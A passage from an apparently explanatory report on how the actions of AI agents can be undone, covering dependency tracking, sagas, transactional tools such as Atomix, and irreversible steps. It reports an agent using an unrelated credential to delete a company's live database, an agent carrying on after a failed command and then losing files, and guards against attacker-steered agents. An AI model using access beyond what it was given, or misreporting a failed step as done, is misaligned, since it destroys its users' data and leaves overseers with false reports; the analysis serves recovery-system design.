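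*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) measured how often coding agents' changes conflict by replaying 747 pairs of pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes. The conflict rate was 19.8% when the same agent wrote both and 41.7% when different agents did. If the lower rate applied to every pair, ten pull requests (45 pairs) would produce about 9 conflicts, and twenty (190 pairs) would produce about 38. A pull request is much larger than a single step, so 19.8% is not an estimate of r for an agent's run. The rates also cover only clashes in the text of the code, so they miss changes that merge cleanly but don't work together. They don't measure how long conflicts take to resolve.

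*AgenticFlict* (2026) found that conflict rates rise quickly as agents' pull requests get larger. Packing the same work into fewer steps therefore wouldn't necessarily make reconciling easier, because each pair of steps would be more likely to conflict.

### Are late fixes more expensive in ordinary software?

Programmers have long believed that a mistake becomes more expensive to fix the longer it goes unfixed. The usual explanation is that later work depends on earlier work, so a small change to the written requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and manuals. A widely copied chart based on projects from the 1970s shows the cost rising steeply from one phase of a project to the next. People from Toshiba and IBM later reported that on large projects, fixing a defect after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as fixing it early.

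In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the belief that problems take more effort to fix the later they are addressed, using 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found no consistent or substantial increase in effort in later phases. They also traced most citations for the effect to a few old sources, whose original data were often no longer available. They suggest that better tools and ways of working that give programmers faster feedback may explain the change.

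This is good evidence against a general law that delay makes repair harder, but its implications for agents are less clear. All 171 projects used the same structured development process, which the employer of two of the researchers had created and promoted. Menzies and colleagues argue that the process mainly records work and doesn't change it much. The study also compared project phases rather than the number of things that depended on each mistake. An average over many problems can stay flat if most of them have few descendants, even if a handful have hundreds. Some of the older evidence fits this reading, since the cost curve was flatter for small projects than for large ones.

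### What would make superlinear growth last?

Undoing one long run takes more work than undoing several short runs of the same total length only if four conditions hold. Later steps must use earlier ones, or at least share state with them. Errors must go unnoticed long enough for the agent to build on them. The short runs must be independent of each other, which is harder to arrange than starting a new session. And the fixed effort of each repair must be small enough that repeating it across the short runs doesn't cancel the savings from splitting the work.

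Even then, the cost may eventually grow only in proportion to the length of the run. By Fekete's lemma, the average per step of any superadditive cost either approaches a fixed value or rises without limit. It must approach a fixed value if the owner undoes each step at most once and undoing a step never costs more than some fixed amount. The cost therefore keeps growing faster than the length only if the average rises without limit. Apart from reconciling pairs, this can happen in at least two ways.

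One is that the owner may have to undo the same part of the run repeatedly. In the chain model, suppose the agent redoes the work after each repair, with the same 1% error rate, and the owner again checks only at the end. The expected number of steps undone over all rounds is then

[p/(1−p)] × n(n + 1)/2

This comes to 51 steps for a run of 100 and about 5,056 for a run of 1,000. No single repair undoes more than the whole run, but the longer run needs about ten repairs, each undoing 500 steps on average.

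The owner has to redo much more work if they can't tell where the error is and restart from the beginning each time. Getting an error-free run would take 2.7 attempts on average for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) derives a similar result for a method that samples an agent's decisions several times and looks for agreement, where the cost rises exponentially with the number of decisions each agent makes in a row. If each agent makes only one decision, the cost of a task with s steps grows only as s ln s, barely faster than linear.

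The other way is that each step of the repair may take more tokens in a longer run. This happens if the agent makes the repair in the same session, because the language model reprocesses the whole context at every call. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows that if each turn adds t tokens, a conversation of n turns processes about t·n²/2 tokens in total. Suppose t is 500. Undoing 40 steps at the end of a 100-step run means processing at least 50,000 tokens 40 times, or 2 million tokens. Undoing 20 steps at the end of a 50-step run takes at least 500,000. The longer run has twice as many steps to undo but needs four times as many tokens.

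Park and colleagues report that providers usually charge only 5 to 10% of the price of new input for context they have recently processed. Even with this discount, rereading made up as much as 73% of the total cost in the longest runs they studied.

Limiting the context to a fixed size makes this part of the cost linear again. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, *Agentic Context Management* estimates savings of about 6-fold over 100 turns and 13-fold over 200. But a shortened context may leave out the record of what each step used, and the agent would then have to work out again which steps to undo.

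## What makes an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones?

The calculations so far assume the owner knows which later steps used which earlier ones. After a real run, the owner has to work this out, and how hard this is depends on how the result of one step reached the next. If the agent passed a value straight from one tool to another, the transfer usually appears in the log. But a value the agent read early on and kept in its context may have influenced any later action without appearing in it.

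### Values passed from one tool to another

An agent often passes one tool's output to another tool as an argument, or input. When the shop's agent imports the price list, the import tool might return the identifier "list-204". The agent then calls a second tool to set the catalogue prices from "list-204". The identifier appears in the log for both calls, so a text search finds the link.

Searching earlier outputs for a value used in a later call stops working once the agent changes the value. Suppose the agent reads a price of $100, takes off 20% and enters $80 in a promotion. No earlier output contains 80, because the language model did the subtraction itself before writing the call. A search can also find false links, since many unrelated products cost $100.

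### Files and records changed in place

A later step can also depend on an earlier one when the agent passes nothing between them. Step 2 of the shop's run writes prices to the catalogue, and step 5 reads the catalogue to generate invoices. Finding this link requires a list of what each step read and wrote.

Such a list is fairly easy to produce for a database query because the query names the tables it uses. But agents often work through a shell, a text interface that can run any program, and a shell command doesn't have to name the files the program will open. Even a well-defined call can change more than its arguments suggest. Lyu and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines, where applying one configuration can set off a series of automatic changes elsewhere.

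They therefore require tool builders to declare what each tool reads and writes. Reconstructing this from outside can miss a lot. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, which infers what agents have read from their web traffic, missed 74% of the reads in their own tests on coding tasks. Anyone who planned an undo from such a record would keep many steps that should be undone.

### Old readings in the context

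Reads that go through a tool are better documented, since the agent's log normally includes the returned value. But the log doesn't show which later actions used that value. The language model picks each action based on the whole context, so anything in it might have influenced the choice.

To be safe, the owner could treat every step as dependent on everything the agent read before it. The run then becomes the chain from the previous section, where one misread price means undoing the logo too. Or the owner could count only the steps that obviously used the misread value, but they would miss some dependent steps.

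Waghmare and Sufi tested a version of the cautious approach, but for approving actions rather than undoing them. Once an agent has read any data, their guard treats every later call that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible and requires a person's approval first. They applied the rule to recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attacker had steered the agent and the harmful action was identifiable. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that required approval only for writes would have stopped it in 18.

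The 11 extra cases all came from treating a web page lookup as a possible leak. A lookup is nominally a read, but the address that the agent requests can contain private data from its context. The cautious rule added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule would have made in 1,209 ordinary runs, because it affected few calls. But an undo based on the same assumption would discard nearly everything after the first bad reading.

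An action can also depend on something the agent didn't find. Suppose the agent searches for existing discount rules, gets no results and writes a new rule. If the search missed an existing rule, the new rule is a mistake that depends on the empty result. A search for every step that used the old rule won't find the step that wrote the new one, because the agent never saw the old rule.

### Memory and summaries

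Some agents save notes to a long-term memory and read them in later sessions. In step 7, the shop's agent saves a summary of the prices. Suppose it reads the summary a week later and uses it to set delivery charges. One log then records the agent saving a note and another records it reading one, so the owner needs both to trace the link from the price list to the delivery charges.

Summaries also mix their sources. The agent might look at thirty orders, six of them at wrong prices, and note that customers respond well to a 10% discount. The owner can't remove the effect of the six bad orders by deleting part of that note. They have to either discard it or rewrite it from corrected data, which requires knowing which orders went into it. The same thing happens when a system replaces the older parts of a long context with a summary.

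The owner can open and correct a saved note, which they can't do with an old reading in the context. But they have to remember that the note exists, because correcting the catalogue doesn't change the agent's memory.

### Reading far more than the task needs

Agents tend to read widely. Lyu and colleagues describe them searching entire code repositories and listing everything in a section of a cluster before they start work. Each item an agent reads is a possible dependency, but most turn out not to matter. For example, one agent may read a shared instructions file before another adds a line to a log at the bottom. The second agent has changed the file, but not any part that the first relied on.

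Even a perfect record of reads would be a poor guide to what to undo, because it would list the real dependencies along with many files that the agent looked at once and ignored. An incomplete record misses some real dependencies, and a record built from an agent's shell commands could easily have both faults.

### How a faulty software image survived its own repair

Other agents and people can also use an agent's results, or change things the agent has already read. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case with two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. In Kubernetes, an image is a packaged program, and a deployment specifies which image to run and how many copies.

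Agent A had a repair job from AIOpsLab, a set of test tasks in operating cloud software. A faulty update had put the wrong image on some of the cluster's deployments, and A had to find them all and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release for a service called geo. A canary is a trial copy of a service that receives a small share of real traffic. B was told to look up which image geo was running and create a canary with the same one.

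| Moment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image, including geo | |
| 2 | | looks up geo's image, which is still the wrong one |
| 3 | | creates the canary with that image |
| 4 | puts the right image on the three deployments | |
| 5 | checks the cluster, sees the canary and judges it to be outside its task | |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the wrong image. Nobody would have noticed right away, because the canary had no running copies until the next release.

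Both agents read everything correctly and followed their instructions. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A's list would have included the canary as a fourth deployment to repair. The outcome matches neither order because B read geo's image before A changed it, which puts B first, but A made its list before B added the canary, which puts A first. This circular ordering cannot arise when one agent takes one step at a time.

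The problem came from what the two agents had read. They never wrote to the same thing, since A changed existing deployments and B created a new one, so the common precaution of keeping agents' writes separate would not have prevented it.

A was undoing the faulty update, which at moment 1 meant repairing three deployments. By the time A had repaired them, B had added a fourth by continuing to work from the faulty state. An undo that takes time therefore can't rely on a list of descendants made at the beginning, because other agents may add more while it runs.

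Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently. Their argument is convincing for the first four moments, when each action was right given what the agent could see, but less so for A's final check. A could see the canary, which used the image A had just removed from three other deployments, and a more careful agent might at least have mentioned the canary.

Standard database methods catch this conflict, but they waste work when an agent reads broadly. In one replay, the system let both agents finish, then checked whether anything B had read had since changed. B had started by listing a whole section of the cluster, so all three of A's repairs counted as conflicts, although only the repair to geo affected the canary. The system discarded about 32 seconds of B's work and made B start again, even though only the canary's image needed changing. Lyu and colleagues'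 own system instead tells B what has changed and lets B make the correction.

The case shows that such a failure can happen in a real cluster, but not how often. Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks by hand so that each pair would conflict, and ran the cluster tasks on a single test machine. When the agents worked without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in an acceptable state. Agents on unrelated tasks would presumably do much better.

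### Undoing an edit after someone else has made one

When somebody else has worked on the same file since the agent did, an undo has two jobs. It has to remove the agent's change and keep the other person's. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

- Restore the whole file from a copy saved before the edit.
- Restore the file only if nobody has changed it since the edit.
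- Use a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from later ones.

They tried each method in four situations, using four small test files with different characters and line endings, for 48 observations. All four files gave the same result every time.

| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore if unchanged | Three-way merge |
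|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file afterwards | original text returns | original text returns | original text returns |
| Someone edits a different paragraph | later edit lost | no undo, later edit kept | agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | later edit lost | no undo, later edit kept | no undo, later edit kept |
| No saved copy is available | agent's edit withheld | agent's edit withheld | agent's edit withheld |

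In the bottom row, the system stopped the agent from making the edit, so only the other 36 of the 48 observations test an undo. Restoring the whole file brought back the original text in all 12 attempts, but in eight of them it also destroyed somebody's later edit. A test that only compared the file with the original would have counted all 12 as successes.

The merge did best, but it relies on where the edits are, which is only a rough guide to whether one depends on the other. Suppose the agent writes in one paragraph that an item costs $100, and a colleague then writes in another that it costs $80 after a 20% discount. The merge would remove the $100 but keep the $80 calculated from it. If two people instead fixed unrelated typos on the same line, the merge would unnecessarily leave a person to decide what to do.

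### An undo command that removes the wrong change

In the Git tests, the documented command for undoing the agent's latest commit removed the wrong commit once a contributor had added another on top. The command moves the branch back by one commit, regardless of who made it. It therefore took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on the disk.

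Waghmare and Sufi also tried checking that the agent's change was still the latest before undoing it. If it wasn't, the check blocked the undo, which protected the contributor's work but left someone to fix the mistake by hand.

In a different Git test, the agent lost information with no other person involved. Git lets a user choose which changes go into the next save, and the chosen version of a file can differ from the one on disk. The agent cleared this selection. Adding the file again selected the version on disk, so the earlier choice was lost.

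### Database rows added after the agent's change

The two jobs of an undo, restoring the original state and preserving later changes, conflicted most clearly in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state but lost the new row. Here too, a check for later changes saved the row only by blocking the undo.

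In another test, the agent changed a row and the database committed the change, so a later rollback did nothing. The same thing happened with the imported price list in the earlier example.

Saving the old value beforehand worked better. The undo wrote that value back only if nobody had changed the agent's row since, so later edits to other rows didn't block it. This is selective undo on a very small scale. Like the text merge, it protects later changes to the same item, but it doesn't correct an invoice that someone has already calculated from the wrong value.

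Waghmare and Sufi chose the 16 Git and SQLite scenarios to test particular claims about recovery. They ran each scenario on two small made-up examples, then repeated the whole set and got identical results. In every case the later edit came after the agent had finished and before the undo began, so the tests don't cover people and agents writing at the same time. The tests are good evidence that ordinary undo commands can destroy later work, but they don't measure how often this happens.

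### Why a tool's name isn't enough to tell whether its effects are reversible

The registry of 536 agent tools from 20 servers gives each tool a default rating, with exceptions for certain inputs. It rates saving a change in Git as exactly restorable. In these tests, that was true in the simplest case but false after a merge or a later change.

The effect of closing a browser tab varies just as much. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. All three restored the text when the page itself saved every keystroke. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy someone's draft or do no harm, depending on the page's design.

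The review of the registry also suggests that a tool's place on the list of exactly restorable tools depends heavily on assumptions about how people will use it. The reviewer, Sufi, agreed with the registry about only one of the 31 tools on that list and rated the other 30 as harder to reverse. Some of the disagreements depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change, or on who could reverse it. Sufi worked alone and approved most of the ratings in batches from AI suggestions, so the review can't establish which set of labels is right.

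### The cost of restoring an old backup at PocketOS

Restoring an older saved state can erase more of the work done since. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in a test environment when a login credential failed. It found another credential in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, without realizing that it also allowed deletions. The deletion also appeared to remove the recent backups, so Crane restored a three-month-old backup.

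The restored database worked, but it was three months out of date and no longer matched the records outside it. Customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Newer clients of PocketOS had no account in the restored database, but Stripe, which handled payments, was still billing them because its records had not been rolled back. Crane spent a day helping clients rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe's payment records, which were the best evidence of what the database was missing.

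Railway, the company that hosted the database, recovered the three months of deleted data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, had described the data as permanently lost, which is how things looked the day after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of learning about the problem that Sunday. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes on Railway's behalf that the customer has all its data back and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

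PocketOS therefore got the three months of records back after about two days without access to them. Some reconciling may still have been needed, because any booking that a rental business entered into the old backup during those two days would have been missing from the recovered database.

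## What happens when a later action cannot be taken back?

Before step 6, the shop's owner can reverse everything that came from the misread price list, because the invoices are only in the shop's own records. In step 6, the agent emails the invoices to customers, and the emails can't be taken back. They depend directly or indirectly on steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, so none of those four steps can be exactly undone either. The owner can still delete the list and type the old prices back in, but customers will still have the invoices.

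The emails don't stop the owner from undoing steps 4 and 7, since they used neither the logo nor the memory entry. Some of the emails may also be harmless. For example, an invoice that covers only another supplier's products, with no discount, would have been the same without the mistake, so the owner can leave it alone.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn this into a score. Before an agent makes a tool call, their system looks for actions that would reverse it and rates each one from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1. A compensation loses points for whatever it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

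φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the sequence π

By this measure, the sequence that removes step 1 would score close to 1 just after step 5 and 0 just after step 6. The score doesn't measure how much work a repair would take, so one trivial email and a hundred wrong payments would both score 0.

### Longer chains are more likely to contain an irreversible step

If each step in a chain of n steps is irreversible with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one step is irreversible is 1 − (1−q)ⁿ. Anthropic's study of tool calls suggests that q is 0.8%.

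An irreversible step in a chain also blocks the exact undo of everything before it. The owner can exactly undo only the steps that came after the last irreversible one, and the expected number of those is

[(1−q)/q] × [1 − (1−q)ⁿ]

| Length of chain | Chance of an irreversible step | Steps still exactly reversible at the end, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 7.7 |
| 50 | 33% | 41 |
| 100 | 55% | 68 |
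| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 124 |

The last column can't exceed (1−q)/q, which is 124 here. However long the chain gets, the owner can exactly undo only about the last 124 steps on average. Early mistakes need the most undoing and are the least likely to fall within those steps.

The real figures depend heavily on the job. An agent that answers customers sends messages all day, while one that edits code may never send any. In a run with fewer dependencies than a chain, the relevant number is how many later actions depend on the mistake, directly or indirectly, rather than how long the run is.

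### Sagas

When an exact undo is impossible, the owner has to compensate. Garcia-Molina and Salem worked out how to do this for a series of steps, using the example of a customer who reserves seats on several flights. A saga lets each reservation commit separately and pairs each transaction Tᵢ with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

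T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either every step finishes, or the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order. To cancel a seat, the compensation subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It can't restore the earlier number, because that would erase any reservations other customers had made since.

Applied to the shop after step 8, a saga would run these compensations from top to bottom:

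| Step | Compensation | Information needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Order stock | cancel the order | order number, cancellation terms | a fee, or goods already on their way |
| 7. Save prices to memory | delete the entry | where the entry is | anything a later session did with it |
| 6. Email the invoices | tell customers to ignore them | recipients, invoice numbers | customers have seen the prices, and some may have paid |
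| 5. Generate the invoices | issue credit notes | invoice numbers and amounts | cancelled invoices in the accounts |
| 4. Replace the logo | put the old logo back | the old image | nothing, but the shop loses a good logo |
| 3. Write the discount rule | restore the old rule | the old rule | orders already placed at the discount |
| 2. Set catalogue prices | restore prices that nobody has changed since | the old prices | sales already made at the wrong prices |
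| 1. Import the list | delete the list | where the list is | nothing |

Because the compensations run in reverse order, the catalogue still has the wrong prices when step 6's compensation runs, so the shop can't yet send corrected invoices. It can only ask customers to ignore the first ones, then write to them again after the agent has redone steps 1 to 5.

Some of what remains depends on people outside the shop. The invoices charge $100 for what should cost $110, which is about 9% too low. If a customer has already paid, the owner must either ask for the difference or accept the loss, and each further payment before the correction creates the same problem. This weakens the earlier argument that the work of undoing must eventually grow in proportion to the length of the run. That argument relies on a fixed limit on the work needed to undo each step, but the work of compensating for an email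 can keep growing as long as people act on it.

The owner could instead honor the invoices already sent and correct only the prices for future sales. Korth and colleagues designed compensation for this kind of repair. They wanted to undo a transaction without disturbing the effects of other transactions that had read its data, as long as the database stayed consistent. The shop would lose 9% on the affected sales but wouldn't have to send anyone a second invoice.

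Sagas were designed to handle interrupted work, which makes them an imperfect fit for the shop. The agent completed all eight steps, so the run would count as a successful saga and nothing would trigger the compensations. In one version of the design, the last step doesn't need a compensation, because the saga ends when that step commits.

The arc42 *saga pattern* warns that a compensation may itself fail, and that a slow payment may go through after the system has given up on it and refunded the customer. It also warns against taking an irreversible action, such as sending an email or a payout, before the saga is sure to finish.

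### Saving information before it is needed

Reversing a step requires information saved before it runs, and asking the agent afterwards isn't a reliable substitute. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which deleted the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse this, the agent looked for the files in the folder it had failed to create.

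*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, avoids this problem for files by saving the old contents before each write. At the end of each turn, it groups that turn's copies into one entry in an undo history. It rates Git commits as less reversible than ordinary file edits because someone else may already have seen them.

A compensation often needs information that doesn't exist until the step has run, such as the confirmation number of a booking. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that each transaction store whatever its compensation will need. They also point out that the system has to keep the compensating program. After a crash, an ordinary database can reverse unfinished work from its log alone, but a saga can't cancel a reservation without the cancellation code. Similarly, the shop can cancel its stock order automatically only if the supplier's cancellation tool still exists and the agent's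 login still works.

### Sagas for AI agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to groups of agents that plan and book travel. Each booking has a compensating action, such as canceling a flight for a fee. The system also records which bookings depend on which, along with confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines. If a flight falls through, the system uses these dependencies to find the hotel and train bookings to cancel, and replans only that part of the trip.

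One test suggests why the record of completed actions should be kept outside the language model. Four models had to revise a wedding-day schedule after a 1:00 traffic alert. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although the original schedule had the driver arriving there at 12:40. An agent that plans its own repair could make a similar mistake and treat an email it has already sent as unsent. The test was a written planning problem given to models from early 2025, so it didn't test compensation on real bookings.

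In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) criticize SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose compensations and fill in their inputs. Their software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for another tool, and finally compensates for the completed calls, handling dependent calls before the ones they depend on. It takes each tool's compensation from the tool's description or the developer's settings, and asks a language model only if neither provides one. On complex problems, it was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery methods based on language models in both running time and token use.

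But if RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the shop, the rollback would probably skip the emails, the most important step, because an email tool is unlikely to come with a compensation. Treating such tools as irreversible would be safer, but it would produce many false alarms.

*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) limits how much can go wrong before the first check. Its agents repair faults in cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues, the agents work in short transactions, and an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. The system then keeps or reverses each transaction based on a score of how serious the fault is. In two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the undo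 agent contributed. The method suits faults that quickly affect the health of a service, whereas a catalogue with prices in the wrong currency would keep running normally.

### Atomix holds irreversible actions until commit

A system can compensate for an irreversible action after the damage is done, but it can also delay the action until the work it depends on is complete. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) does this with software that sits between the agent and its tools. The software groups related tool calls into a transaction and handles each call according to its type.

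| Type of effect | Example | When the tool runs | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | booking a hotel | immediately | Atomix compensates |
| Bufferable | changing a local file | at commit | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | sending an email | at commit | Atomix discards the call |

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, so the agent gets real confirmation numbers. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings, and the customer never receives a confirmation.

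Before a transaction can commit, the software running the agent seals it so that it can't add more reads or effects. Atomix then waits for earlier transactions on the same records to finish. If one of them changed something that this transaction had read, Atomix cancels the transaction and retries it with the new data.

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before the tool acted, some timed out, and some failed after the tool acted but before the agent received the reply. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or unfinished repairs. With a 30% fault rate, Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks cleanly. Six alternatives, including sagas and no protection, completed between 0% and 7% cleanly.

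The exception was checkpoint and replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and repeats the work from there. It reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix, so this test doesn't show that either is better. The samples were also small. Atomix scored 73% with a 10% fault rate but 60% without faults, where it was tested on ten tasks.

The difference was much clearer for messages that should never have been sent. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 attempts in which the transaction failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or an outdated reading.

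| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool labeled as the wrong type | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 messages that were supposed to go out, so Atomix didn't avoid sending invalid messages by blocking everything. The saga sent the invalid message except when a final check rejected the transaction. Checkpoint and replay failed after tool errors and timeouts because repeating the work sent the message again. Two other methods also sent no invalid messages, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of special code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

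As the last row suggests, the protection depends on how accurately developers label their tools. Atomix also can't send several messages as a single unit. If it releases the shop's invoices and the mail server fails partway through, only some customers will receive theirs. Atomix records which messages went out, but it can't recall them.

### Tool failures and wrong decisions

In these tests, something goes wrong while the transaction is still open. With the shop's mistake, step 1 returns a list, every later call succeeds, and nothing is out of date, so the transaction commits. Atomix would hold the emails until the commit and then send them with the wrong prices.

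Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Atomix does not catch invalid content on its own. In their test, it committed all 22 transactions with invalid content when it had no added check, and none when a check ran just before commit. A currency check could have caught the shop's mistake in the same way, but only if somebody had thought to write one. Atomix treats effects as final after commit, so it cannot help an owner who notices the mistake a week later.

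*UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover, also concentrates on failures around individual tool calls. Its main experiments interrupt a call after the tool has made a change but before the agent receives confirmation. This is a good test of whether an agent will repeat an action that already worked, but it doesn't test whether the agent can repair a week of work based on a wrong price.

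Wang and colleagues reviewed recovery systems for agents from 2026 and found that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services. They also cite a security study in which rolling back an agent led to a double payment. If a rollback removes the agent's record of a payment but not the payment itself, the agent may make a second payment that also can't be undone.

### Recovery in real use

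In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of recovery in 50 agent systems. Twelve were research systems, and the other 38 were coding agents and other tools already in use. None of the 38 could compensate for what an agent had done in outside services. Two had something similar, but it only cleaned up the software's own records after a failure. Three of the research systems had tested real compensation, but only on benchmarks.

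Among the 38 systems, Hapuarachchi found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one, 45 described a failure, and the rest were unclear. Undo and rollback features fully recovered the run in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint did so in one of 27. In one case, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes.

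These numbers aren't failure rates, because most of the reports came from GitHub pages where people describe problems, and few people post there to say that an undo worked. AI agents also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Even so, logs did noticeably better than the features that restore an earlier state. They led to a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and never failed outright, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair it themselves.

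### Does delaying irreversible actions solve the problem?

Doing irreversible actions last, or holding them for a while, works for any mistake that somebody finds during the delay. If the shop held its emails for a day and the owner noticed the wrong currency that afternoon, steps 1 to 5 would all still be exactly reversible. Even holding the emails until the end of the run would help, because errors often surface late and may not be visible yet when an email is sent halfway through.

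Each extra day of delay catches fewer mistakes. Suppose one invoice in 100 is wrong, and each day somebody notices half of the remaining mistakes. Holding 100 invoices for a day catches half a mistake on average, or one mistake for every 200 invoice-days of waiting. A second day catches only a quarter of a mistake, which requires 400 invoice-days per mistake, and a third day requires 800. The 99 correct invoices wait too, so the shop gets paid later.

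Waiting can also cause conflicts and delays. Atomix added almost no delay in its tests, but the workflows were short. A transaction that stays open for a day gives other people more time to change something it has read, which would force the agent to redo the work. An agent that stops responding can also hold up later transactions on the same records until the system stops waiting for it.

Refusing to make hard-to-reverse calls at all has even greater drawbacks. Kang and colleagues' system blocks any call that scores below 0.8. In simulated airline tasks, this raised the average task score of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18, perhaps because it stopped weaker models from making bad bookings. But scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. For one stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, the score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The task score doesn't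 directly measure how much harm the system prevented, so some of this loss may have been worthwhile.

Some irreversible actions can't be held until the end of a run, because the agent needs their results to continue. The shop's agent needs the supplier's actual reply to the stock order before it can put a delivery date on the website, and a notice that the order is queued isn't enough. Similarly, the agent that had to ask a colleague where a file was could never have finished its run if the system had held the question until the end.

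The system could instead commit the work so far, send the question and start a new transaction when the answer arrives. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend transactions of roughly this size, each covering one phase of an agent's work instead of a whole run. But each commit makes the earlier work final, so if an agent asks ten questions in a run, the delay protects only the work it has done since the most recent question.

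## Do idempotent and declarative environments keep undo cheap?

Much of the work of undoing step 1 is correcting everything the agent copied or calculated from the wrong prices. Suppose the agent had instead edited a single file listing the prices the shop should have, and a program generated everything else from that file. The owner could then fix the currency by changing one line, however many steps the agent had taken since the mistake.

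Systems like this are common. Kubernetes works in much this way, and so do many tools that people and agents use to set up servers. If most agents worked in such environments, the effort of undoing an early mistake might hardly depend on the length of the run.

### Idempotent, invertible and commuting operations

Software that follows a description usually relies on idempotent operations. An operation f is idempotent if doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once:

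f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting a price to $80 is idempotent, but adding $5 to it isn't. Idempotence is easy to confuse with invertibility and commutativity. An operation f has an inverse g if g can recover the starting value from the result alone, meaning g(f(x)) = x for every x. Two operations f and h commute if their order makes no difference, meaning f(h(x)) = h(f(x)) for every x.

| Operation on an item | Idempotent? | Inverse that needs no saved data | Commutes with others of its kind? |
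|---|---|---|---|
| Set the price to $80 | yes | none | only if both set the same price |
| Add $5 to the price | no | subtract $5 | yes |
| Raise the price by 5% | no | divide by 1.05 | yes |
| Add the tag "sale" if it is missing | yes | none, since the item may already have had the tag | yes |

An idempotent operation is safe to repeat, but if it changes anything, it can't have an inverse that recovers the old state from the new state alone. If f had such an inverse, applying it to both sides of f(f(x)) = f(x) would give f(x) = x, so f would never change anything. Restoring the old catalogue prices therefore requires a saved copy.

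Burgess and Couch (2021), in *On system rollback and totalised fields*, reach the same conclusion by treating a computer's settings as numbers. Setting a value is like multiplying the old value by zero and adding the new one. Reversing this is like dividing by zero, because the result contains nothing of the old value.

Administrators still have a good reason to set values instead of adjusting them. Adding 5 to an unknown number gives another unknown number, but setting it to 80 always gives 80. Burgess built the configuration tool Cfengine on this principle. Burgess and Couch accept that such changes can't be reversed in exchange for a predictable result.

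### Removing an early write

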